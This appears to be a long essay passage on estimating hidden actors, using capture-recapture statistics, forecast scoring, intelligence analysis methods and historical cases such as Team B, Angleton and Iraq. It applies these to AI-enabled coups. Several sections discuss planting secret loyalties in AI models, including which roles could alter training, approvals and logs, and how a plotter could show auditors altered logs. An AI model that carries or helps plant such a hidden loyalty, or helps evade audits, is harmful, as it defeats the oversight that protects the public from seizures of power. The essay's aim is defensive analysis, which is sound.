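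The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other. If the charity had copied ten more names from the police, it would have 40 names, 16 of them shared, and the estimate would fall to 100. The estimate is also too low if some people are better at hiding than others. Suppose 100 of the 200 are careless and have a 40% chance of getting onto each list, while the other 100 are careful and have a 4% chance. Each list would have about 44 names, the lists would share about 16, and the estimate would be about 120. People who avoid every list don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

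Aliases cause the opposite error. If two of the six people on both lists appear under different names and nobody notices, the counted overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to 300.

With three or more lists, statisticians can measure whether some lists share more names than chance would produce, and correct for it. They call this multiple systems estimation. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, used it to estimate the number of potential victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom in 2013. Local authorities, charities, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies and the public had reported 2,744 people between them. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000 and called the findings tentative. Only 252 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, so the estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 unrecorded potential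 victims depended heavily on those 252.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets in which the true number of unrecorded victims was 8,432. Silverman's procedure for choosing which links between lists to include gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% ranges contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including every link between pairs of lists raised that to 94.4%, but the range for the real British total then ran from about 6,000 to 21,000. Another standard way of choosing links, which also considered links among three lists, put the British total at 5,552. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that officials would do better to track the number of known victims.

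Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, reported that two other methods put the British total at about 22,000 to 23,000. Both methods gave about 11,000 to 12,000 when he left out reports from the public, which were hard to match with other records. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* but did not settle the argument.

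Binette and Steorts (2021) got more encouraging results in a later test, described in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. They estimated the known length of a list from the other lists. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 people, and the estimate of that number was based on the 40 who were also on other lists. Across about ten such tests on British, Dutch and Australian data, the best method's 95% ranges contained the right answer 90% of the time, and its estimates were usually somewhat low. But everyone in these tests was on at least one list, so the results are little help in judging how well the method counts people whom no list would catch. Binette and Steorts also calculated that fairly modest differences in visibility could make an estimate half the true number, even with six lists. With two lists, such differences always make the estimate too low,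 while with three or more it can be too low or too high. Researchers can't tell which from the data, because the data contain nothing about the people on no list.

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) still recommends the method as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall number of victims, and recommends a new estimate every three years. Estimates by various methods have ranged from 8,300 to 136,000, partly because researchers define modern slavery differently. The Home Office would first have to stop merging repeated referrals of the same person into one record, because this destroys the overlaps the method relies on.

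Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden group from the overlap between two lists of its members, but nobody has a list of people plotting an AI-enabled coup. Lists of foreign agents inside AI companies are more plausible, since company security teams, the FBI and allied intelligence services might each keep one. But companies pass their suspicions to the FBI, so some names would be on both lists for that reason alone, and the most careful agents would be on none of them. The lists would also contain innocent suspects. They would probably be very short as well, which would make the estimate unstable. Two lists of five people that share one name give an estimate of 25. If they share two names, the estimate is 12 or 13, and if they share none, there is no estimate because the formula divides by zero.

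Copying and careful hiding both lower the estimate, so an official who knew of nine agents and got an estimate of 25 might treat 25 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. With lists this short, though, luck could also make the estimate far too high. Soviet spying in the 1940s would be a better test. Historians could draw up separate lists from decoded cables, defectors' testimony and notes on KGB files, estimate the total number of spies, and see how many of the missing ones turn up as governments release more records.

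### Setting the size of "all others"

An analyst who can't count hidden actors can still set aside some probability for them before naming anyone, which avoids the error people made in the fault-tree experiment. The analyst then needs a reason to choose, for example, 10% rather than 40%.

An analyst could estimate how often threat lists miss coup leaders by collecting lists that experts wrote before a set of coups and checking whether each coup's leader was on the most recent list before it. If the lists missed the leaders of nine out of 25 coups, the miss rate would be 36%, the same as the share of successful coups led by officers without political power in Albrecht and colleagues' data. With only 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

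In the earlier invented example, "all others" had 10%. Raising that to 36% and shrinking the rest in proportion cuts company leaders from 40% to 28%, heads of state from 30% to 21% and military officers from 20% to 14%. The unidentified actors now have the largest share as a group.

The analyst could then score these forecasts. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recommends measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If people missing from the list really lead 36% of coups, an analyst who always gives them a 10% chance will average about 0.30, and one who always gives them 36% will average about 0.23. The difference should show over many coups, though a single coup proves little. The analyst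 who always says 36% will be right on average without ever identifying the cases where a surprise is more likely, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would also measure how well forecasts tell likely events from unlikely ones.

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked 36 of its past assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, eight not yet proved wrong and three wrong. Yet the committee had failed to forecast the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950. The review could not count these failures as errors because it marked only forecasts the committee had made. To estimate how large "all others" should be, an evaluator therefore has to start with the events that occurred and check them against the earlier lists.

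The evaluator also needs strict rules. The British committee admitted that it had worded some judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin for error. Riehle mentions that an evaluator might count a forecast as broadly right if it predicted a coup but named the wrong leaders. That might be reasonable for a diplomat deciding whether to leave the country, but a threat list needs to identify the right leaders.

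If no old lists exist, the record of coups alone can provide a rough estimate. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If four kinds of post appear exactly once among 25 coup leaders, the chance that the next leader will come from a new kind of post is about 4 in 25, or 16%.

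Both calculations assume that future coups will resemble past ones. The lists of people who might use AI to seize power are too recent to have a track record, and a share taken from military coups may be wrong for a company or an intelligence agency. The share also depends on how broad the categories are. A list of 25 named people will often miss the leader of a military coup, whom a list with the category "military officials" would usually include.

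A list of likely coup plotters can look less accurate than it is if warnings based on it prevent some attempts. Suppose 20 people on the list and ten people off it would each attempt a coup. If warnings stop half of the listed people, each group makes ten attempts, and the list appears to have missed 50% of the plotters instead of 33%. An analyst predicting who will act next should use the 50% figure, because the warnings will continue. But a government that stopped watching the listed people because of that figure would lose the warnings that prevented ten attempts.

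### Competing hypotheses and the deception checklist

Intelligence agencies have other techniques for keeping analysts from overlooking hidden explanations. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

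Here is a small example for an imaginary intelligence agency that says nothing about how it uses AI.

| Evidence | No plot | Careless plot | Careful plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps its AI budget secret | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It uses a model that finds software flaws | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reporters have found no sign of a plot | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Legislators with clearance inspected its logs and found nothing | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits poorly |

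The secret budget and the hacking model are consistent with every hypothesis, so they can't help the analyst choose between them. The lack of news reports counts against a careless plot but not a careful one. Only the inspection distinguishes a careful plot from no plot, so the analyst would learn more from a second inspection than from another year of checking the news.

The matrix leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. A simple count of the evidence against each one ranks a careful plot just behind no plot, which makes a careful plot look far more likely than it is. The formula for silence corrects this. Suppose the analyst starts with 95% for no plot, 3% for a careless one and 2% for a careful one, and thinks a careless plot had a 5% chance of escaping both the reporters and the inspection, compared with 70% for a careful plot. If we ignore false alarms, the chance of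 a careful plot after the silence is about 1.5%, and the chance of a careless one is about 0.2%.

Heuer warned analysts not to dismiss deception merely because they saw no evidence of it, since a good deception would leave little. He wanted them to keep it on their list of hypotheses until they had disproved it or at least searched for it systematically. This is sensible advice when a hypothesis takes little effort to keep, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act, because an unproven plot can stay on the list indefinitely.

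CIA analysts look for deception using a checklist that covers an opponent's motive, opportunity and means to deceive. They consider what the opponent would gain from deception, which channels it could use to pass on false information, what it would lose if someone found out, and whether it can see if the deception is working. They also consider the opponent's past behaviour, how easily it could manipulate their sources, and whether independent sources agree.

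These questions might have helped before India's 1998 nuclear tests, since Indian officials had a reason to hide the preparations and knew what the satellites could see. But an intelligence agency will nearly always have the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, because deceiving people is part of its job. The checklist therefore gives a reason to distrust what an agency discloses about itself, but it doesn't help distinguish an agency plotting a coup from one protecting its informants.

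There seems to be no published controlled test of the checklist, but researchers have tested Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses several times. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, describes one experiment. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, from figures on how common various traits were in each. Some used Heuer's method, which they had just learned, while the others worked however they liked. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Both groups rated a possibility as more probable when the question split it into parts, as support theory predicts.

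In a 2019 paper on the method, Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied how fifty analysts reasoned. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The two papers describe very similar tasks and may involve the same fifty people, so they shouldn't count as independent results.

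Other tests have found little benefit. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that, in a realistic intelligence exercise, the method didn't significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias in a group of 24 people, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis.

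These experiments are fairly good evidence that Heuer's method doesn't help analysts weigh evidence, but weaker evidence about whether it helps them account for hidden actors. The experimenters in the tribe task told everyone the four possibilities, so nobody had to think of a fifth, and no tribe was trying to look like another. The method might still help by making analysts list "a covert faction" as a possibility before they start. A better test would leave the right answer out of the material analysts receive and count how many in each group thought of it.

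Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also found that adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the answers of several analysts cut the average error by 61%. Anyone who publishes a ranking of possible usurpers could do the same with little effort. But if every analyst has left out the same faction, averaging their answers will leave it out too.

Intelligence agencies have done little to test whether their analytic standards improve forecasts. American evaluators grade a sample of reports each year on things such as the use of sources and whether the writer considered alternatives. According to Riehle, they normally do not grade accuracy because it is so hard to establish. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call the reliance on such standards a "massive institutional bet" that they lead to better forecasts.

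### Ranking access instead of people

An analyst can also rank forms of access instead of trying to name people. To do this, the analyst lists the steps a plot requires, works out who can take each one, and finds the smallest group that could take them all. For example, planting a secret loyalty in a company's model might require changing the training, approving the change and removing the evidence from the logs.

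| Position | Change the training | Approve the change | Alter the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, by order | Yes | Yes, by order |
| Training engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Senior reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| System administrator | No | No | Yes |

If AI systems carry out the orders, the chief executive can do everything alone, and so could an unknown deputy with the same permissions, but anyone else needs two partners.

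This approach also deals with covert factions more easily than a list of names does. An engineer, a reviewer and an administrator could together plant the loyalty, whether or not they have met. A company with 20 engineers, five reviewers and four administrators has 400 possible groups like this. Nobody could investigate them all, but the company can make every one of them less dangerous by changing the rules. If it also takes away the chief executive's power to order exceptions, nobody can complete the plot alone, but if it lets an engineer act as an administrator at weekends, the plot needs only two people instead of three.

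However, a ranking based only on access doesn't account for motive. Four hundred groups could plant the loyalty, and probably none of them wants to. A chief executive and a deputy with equal permissions would also rank the same, even though one may be much more likely to try. Such a ranking is therefore more useful for deciding which permissions a company should restrict than for deciding whom it should suspect.

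This method also depends on knowing the real permissions. The official table won't show that an executive's assistant knows the executive's password, or that a foreign intelligence service has broken into an administrator's account. Outside researchers rarely see even the official table. The list of routes can be incomplete, just as a list of people can. A company trying to list every route through its own training system may forget that a supplier could tamper with the data before it arrives, so the analyst needs an "all others" line for routes too.

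### Safeguards that work whoever the plotter is

Once the analyst knows which forms of access are dangerous, a company or government can protect them without deciding whom it suspects. Davidson and colleagues propose several such protections.

One method is to share advanced AI widely. Ideally, the public would have AI that is good at planning and general intellectual work. If that is too risky, many people inside the company that develops it should have access, along with auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and legislative branches of government. Someone secretly plotting to seize power would then face opponents with AI about as good as their own, and would find it harder to hide how capable the best models were.

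But sharing also gives better AI to any hidden plotter among the recipients. Sharing helps most against a leader who would otherwise be the only one with the best models, and it could make a disloyal engineer more dangerous. The company can reduce this problem by recording how people use a model and preventing them from retraining it or switching off its safeguards. Davidson and colleagues wouldn't share everything equally. They want substantial government oversight of AI-assisted weapons development, for example, and close monitoring of AI that is very good at hacking.

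Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to check models for secret loyalties. Auditors who search for signs of tampering could find a loyalty without knowing who the principal is. They would get access to the model's internals, its training data, the training code and a detailed history of changes to that code, since planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that show up there. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Davidson and colleagues suggest that an internal team do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. That is better than nothing, but the people doing the deeper audit would work for the chief executive.

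For the armed forces, Davidson and colleagues recommend developing systems with AI from several independent projects, and dividing control so that no one person can command enough of them to stage a coup. The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how much of the force a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of having a secret loyalty in its systems. If one supplier provides all the robots, there is a 2% chance that a plotter controls the whole force. Now suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, their risks are independent, and any compromised systems are loyal to the same plotter. The chance that the plotter controls at least two-thirds of the force is then only about 0.1%, but the chance of controlling at least one-third rises from 2% to about 6%. One-third could be enough if the other robots stood by, so using several suppliers makes a coup less likely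 only if the uncompromised systems would resist.

The suppliers also have to actually be independent. If all three build on the same company's model, a loyalty planted in that model could affect the entire force. Davidson and colleagues similarly worry that AI from a single leading project may design most military systems and leave the same weaknesses in all of them.

The person who runs any of these safeguards may be the hidden actor. A chief executive can choose a lenient auditor. A system administrator who is part of the plot can show the auditors altered logs. Even if a government orders military AI from three suppliers, a faction in the office that writes the specifications could ask all three for the same hidden weakness. Hiring a second inspector to watch the first doesn't solve the problem if the same person appoints both.

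Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections. They reply that some are hard for a leader to remove alone, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many people would consider seizing power only if they had an easy chance, so making it harder could prevent most attempts. This second argument is more convincing for a leader who becomes tempted over time than for a foreign agent or a faction that has been planning for years.

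Inspection doesn't require a perfectly trustworthy inspector. If two auditors each have a 5% chance of working for the plotter, and different institutions choose them independently, the chance that both do is 0.25%. If the plotter can influence both appointments, that chance could be close to 5%. Limiting inspectors' access to what their work requires also helps. An auditor who can read a company's logs but not change them might cover up someone else's plot, but couldn't use that access to plant a hidden loyalty in its models. An intelligence agency can test a company's security without permission to alter the company's models, and other bodies can see the results too.

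## When suspicion of hidden actors goes too far

Analysts who have missed something hidden may overcorrect and start to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. This happened in American intelligence in the 1960s, in 1976 and again in 2002, each time in reaction to an earlier failure to notice something real.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts compete with government analysts in assessing the Soviet Union. A board of presidential advisers had pushed for the contest because it thought the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments, understated Soviet progress in weapons. The estimates of the mid-1960s had in fact predicted too few Soviet missiles. Two of the three outside groups worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people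 usually mean by Team B.

Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), considered whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines, which the United States relied on to strike back after a nuclear attack. Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. The Soviet Union lagged in that technology and was heavily researching other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake. The official estimate gave this research little chance of success within ten years. Team B's report argued that with so much money going into the work, the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand", and that the Soviets might therefore already have deployed one.

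But you would also expect a large research programme to have nothing to show for it if the problem was too hard. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that the Soviets had a working system in service, and a 30% chance that such a system would escape notice. Seeing no system should have lowered the 20% estimate to about 7%, or left it unchanged if American intelligence had no means of noticing one, but nothing in the argument could have raised it.

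Team B wrote only that the Soviets "could" have deployed something, and it asked for a thorough review of the evidence. It was fair to complain that the official estimate was very confident about research its analysts admitted they knew little about. The Soviet navy fitted some attack submarines with wake sensors, but there is no public evidence that these could find American missile submarines across the open ocean, which was the ability that mattered. Team B also cast doubt on the sceptics by suggesting that readers might suspect the official analysts of wanting to protect the American submarine programme.

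Team B's members had twelve weeks, and the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that this choice had determined the outcome in advance. The committee declined to judge whose estimates were right, and it credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. At least one of Team B's forecasts was badly wrong. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the historian Anne Hessing Cahn later put the actual number at 235.

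Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises it for exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that foreign leaders think as Americans do, and argues that this habit still distorts American assessments. The criticism has held up well. Admiral Jeremiah found the same fault in 1998, after the CIA failed to foresee India's nuclear tests. But knowing that Soviet leaders thought differently could not establish whether they had a submarine detector.

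The episode's effect on American defence spending is hard to measure. Gary Hart, a senator on the committee, wrote that these estimates could affect tens of billions of dollars of that spending, and he called the contest camouflage for a political effort to make them bleaker. Spending rose steeply from the end of the 1970s, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have pushed it up anyway.

### Angleton's search for a mole

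James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had been a friend of Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet agent, so he knew a mole could go unnoticed for years. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the United States. He said the KGB had an agent inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn. According to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), Angleton became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the CIA at high levels and was using its agents there to help deceive the agency.

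Golitsyn's warning gave Angleton a reason to dismiss any later defector who disagreed with it. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964 and contradicted some of Golitsyn's claims. The CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years without trial, much of that time in solitary confinement. It eventually accepted him as genuine and paid him compensation.

An internal CIA study from 1976 describes how the officers handling the case treated a lead from Nosenko. He had suggested that the agency try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet diplomats in New York and Paris. Other sources confirmed that both men might be open to an approach, since they drank heavily, had marital problems and enjoyed life abroad. Intelligence officers normally trust a lead more if a separate source confirms it, but these officers took the confirmation as support for their suspicion that the KGB was offering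 the man in New York as bait. Yet they would hardly have taken Nosenko's word alone if nobody else had mentioned the man. The study concluded that once they believed every Soviet source might be following one master plan, they could no longer treat any source as independent.

The CIA investigated about 40 of its own officers and found no mole among them. Peter Karlow came under suspicion partly because Golitsyn thought the mole's name began with K, and the agency forced him to resign in 1963. It sent Paul Garbler, its first station chief in Moscow, to a minor post in Trinidad and passed over Richard Kovich for promotion for years. It later cleared all three, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that let the agency compensate officers it had wronged.

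The search also damaged the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. Nearly all of its best sources in the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so by treating volunteers as bait, the agency was turning away the people it most needed. Senior officers interviewed for the study said the affair had set their programmes back several years. The study could not establish how many agents the CIA had lost.

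Angleton's colleagues had little chance to correct him because he never wrote down a complete account of the plot he believed in. He told different people different parts of it, usually in conversation. After he left, analysts went through his staff's files and found no support for his central claims about the KGB's influence. Some former officers think his search for a mole in the 1960s, which found none, left the CIA too reluctant to suspect its own staff. That reluctance may have helped Aldrich Ames, a real Soviet mole, to spy from 1985 until his arrest in 1994.

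### Iraq in 2002

In November 1990 American intelligence agencies thought that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected an organised programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had a large one and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, describes how strongly this discovery influenced analysts over the following decade.

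In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate said that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and in most agencies' view was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Searches after the 2003 invasion showed that all of this was wrong. The commission that later reviewed the intelligence thought it had been reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding weapons, since it had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors. But analysts became so sure of the hypothesis that they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

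The clearest example is a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was lying, so its statement wasn't evidence either way. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. That was good evidence that the tubes were for rockets, and analysts in effect set it aside. The commission wrote that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

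The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* recounts that American intelligence largely discounted accurate denials from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, and from Iraqi scientists, while using false stories from exiles.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no such weapons. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, first studied the intelligence failure for the government. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he was struck that the agencies didn't reconsider, even after the inspectors found nothing at a supposed biological weapons site and saw the tubes being used as rocket parts. He suspected that many analysts stopped examining the evidence closely once they saw that war was coming.

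Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that if it did, the inspectors had a 40% chance of finding nothing in their first round. An empty first round should have lowered the analyst's estimate from 80% to 62%. This is close to Jervis's view that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. A second empty round, equally thorough and at unconnected sites, would have lowered the estimate to 39%.

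The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that analysts also found it hard to believe Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors, when doing so caused him such political harm, if he had nothing to hide. In Time's summary, the CIA later explained that it had believed Saddam must still be lying because he had lied about his weapons before. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its weapons in 1991, along with many of the records, and couldn't prove afterwards that the weapons were gone. Jervis points out that Saddam's behaviour before the invasion made little sense even if he did have weapons, since it was almost certain to get him overthrown. If the agencies had noticed this, they might have begun to doubt that he had them.

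The war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied countries and many thousands of Iraqis, by Time's count. It would be unfair to blame the analysts for all of this. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their assessments, and Jervis wrote in The New York Review of Books that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had reached similar conclusions. He also thinks accurate intelligence probably wouldn't have changed the decision to invade. The National Security Archive, which is more critical of the politicians, argues that the campaign for war began before the intelligence was ready. On either account, the analysts didn't cause the war, though they made it easier to justify.

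### Why silence can't count as proof

In all three cases, evidence of the hidden thing would have increased suspicion, and so did the lack of evidence. Nobody can consistently hold both views. As with the chief executive and the secret agency earlier, the estimates after a sign and after silence have to average out to the one the analyst started with:

P(plot) = P(sign) × P(plot | sign) + P(silence) × P(plot | silence)

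The vertical bar means "given". An average can't be lower than both of the numbers averaged, so the two results can't both raise suspicion.

For the chief executive, there was a 23% chance of seeing a sign that would raise the estimate from 5% to about 17%. If an analyst would also raise it to 8% after seeing no sign, the average estimate would be about 10%. Either the analyst should have started at 10%, or seeing no sign should lower the estimate.

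Silence is grounds for suspicion only if plotters are more likely than innocent people to stay silent, and in that case speaking up should lower suspicion. For example, an analyst who suspects an executive for never asking for unmonitored access to a model should be less suspicious of an executive who does ask. Few people who find silence sinister would accept this conclusion.

The mistake is easy to make because it resembles a correct inference. Suppose an analyst is considering whether a country has a secret weapons programme and, if so, how well hidden it is.

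| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| Badly hidden programme | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Well-hidden programme | 20% | 75% | 30% |

After an empty search, the chance of a well-hidden programme rises from 20% to 30%, but the chance of any programme falls from 70% to 40%. An analyst who looks only at the first figure will become more suspicious, although the search should have been reassuring. Analysts can guard against this by writing down before the search how each result would change the estimate, and by having someone else check that the revised estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original one.

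### Seeing a plan behind muddle

Heuer described a related bias in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. People tend to see the actions of other governments and groups as centrally directed, and are slow to recognise accidents, coincidences and unintended consequences. Heuer drew on Jervis's earlier research, which relied mainly on historical cases, so this bias has less experimental support than availability bias. It probably arises partly because outsiders see what an organisation does but not the confusion and arguments inside it.

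In 1968 the CIA's inspector general criticised the officers in the Nosenko case for describing Soviet intelligence as working against them on a massive scale and hardly ever making a mistake. Angleton even believed that the split between China and the Soviet Union, which led to border fighting in 1969, was a KGB deception. Team B objected that official analysts looked at each Soviet weapon separately and missed the larger plan. Analysts of Iraq assumed that Saddam was following a steady, coherent policy. Jervis writes that Saddam seems to have lacked both a coherent plan and full control of his own government.

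Several people doing similar things at the same time isn't strong evidence of a secret plan, though such plans do sometimes exist, as one did at Biopreparat. If three AI companies all restricted staff access to their best models in the same month, they might be coordinating in secret, or each might have been reacting to news of the same theft.

One test in Heuer's later study of the Nosenko case compares what a service would give up in a deception with what it could gain. A service that plants a false defector has to give away some real secrets to make the defector credible. If those secrets are worth more than the deception could plausibly achieve, the defector is probably genuine. The test isn't conclusive, since an analyst may misjudge what the other side values, but it allows new information to count in the suspect's favour.

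### The dispute over conspiracy theories

Philosophers have debated the same problem with conspiracy theories. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley accepts that some conspiracies, such as Watergate, are real, and that investigators should expect to find planted evidence. He therefore doesn't reject a theory just because it is hard to disprove. But he worries that as years pass without confirmation, believers have to suppose that more and more people are lying, first the police, then the reporters who looked into the case, and later the courts and the scientists. Eventually they distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything they haven't seen for themselves.

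Charles Pigden replies that history is full of conspiracies, so much of it would be impossible to understand if we made it a general policy not to believe in them. Lee Basham objects that Keeley assumes public institutions are basically trustworthy, when that is often the point in dispute. Philosophers now call people who think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class "generalists", and those who want to judge each theory on its own evidence "particularists". M Dentith, a prominent particularist, thinks many people dismiss such theories without investigating them.

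Suspicion of hidden actors has been right in some cases and apparently wrong in others. People who blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on a weapons laboratory were right, although they had to believe that Soviet officials were lying and that some respected Western scientists were wrong. People who thought Nosenko was a plant had to distrust every source who supported him, and they seem to have been wrong.

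Assuming another liar weakens a theory more when the witnesses are independent. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance of a plot. Three people who would know then deny it, and each had a 30% chance of lying if the plot was real. If they decided separately, the investigator's estimate should fall to about 3%. If all three take orders from the suspected organisation and would have lied together, it should fall only to 23%. Keeley's argument is therefore strong against a theory in which unconnected newspapers, courts and foreign governments are all lying, but much weaker against one about a single secretive agency. A particularist can accept both conclusions.

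### Misplaced suspicion in AI policy

A secret loyalty is easier to allege than to disprove. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's model is secretly loyal to its chief executive, and auditors run tests with a 60% chance of finding such a loyalty if it exists. If they find nothing, the rival's estimate should fall to about 2%. But if the rival says that passing the tests only shows how well the company has hidden the loyalty, nothing the company does will help. It is fairer to require accusers to say beforehand which test results would count in the company's favour.

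A smaller dispute shows how hard it can be to dispel a suspicion about hidden backers. In 2025 OpenAI, which was being sued by Elon Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, asking about links to Musk among other things. OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion, since one of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief in that lawsuit opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Encode and another group, the Midas Project, said that Musk didn't fund them. But even by showing its accounts, a group can't prove that nobody is secretly backing it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers became unwilling to cover the group because of the dispute.

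Governments can do more damage. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding such links, and a year later dropped the case because they couldn't prove it. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. The campaign wasn't specific to AI, but a repeat could hit AI especially hard. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Some Chinese espionage is real, but a company that treated all these people as suspects would lose many innocent researchers for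 each spy it stopped.

A purge can also help a real plotter, as the Turkish trials did by emptying posts that other plotters could fill. If an AI company dismissed three of its five senior reviewers over a rumoured conspiracy, a conspirator on the staff would have only two reviewers left to win over or deceive, and might get to recommend the replacements.

Fear of a hidden plot can also become a reason to take power first. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control. Emails made public through his later lawsuit show that he feared Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared this fear, so it was a bad idea to set up a company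 in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Hassabis was a visible actor, and the emails contain no evidence that he wanted a dictatorship. Musk didn't get control, and he left OpenAI's board in 2018.

Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI, and he may have meant it. But someone who sincerely fears a secret rival has much the same reasons as a plotter to want sole control, unmonitored access and loyal systems. Reeves's fear of the Pentagon has this effect in Davidson and colleagues' scenario. An executive's coworkers can refuse a request for exceptional powers to stop a hidden enemy without first deciding whether the enemy exists. If the threat is real, the company can give the powers to several people who must agree before using them.
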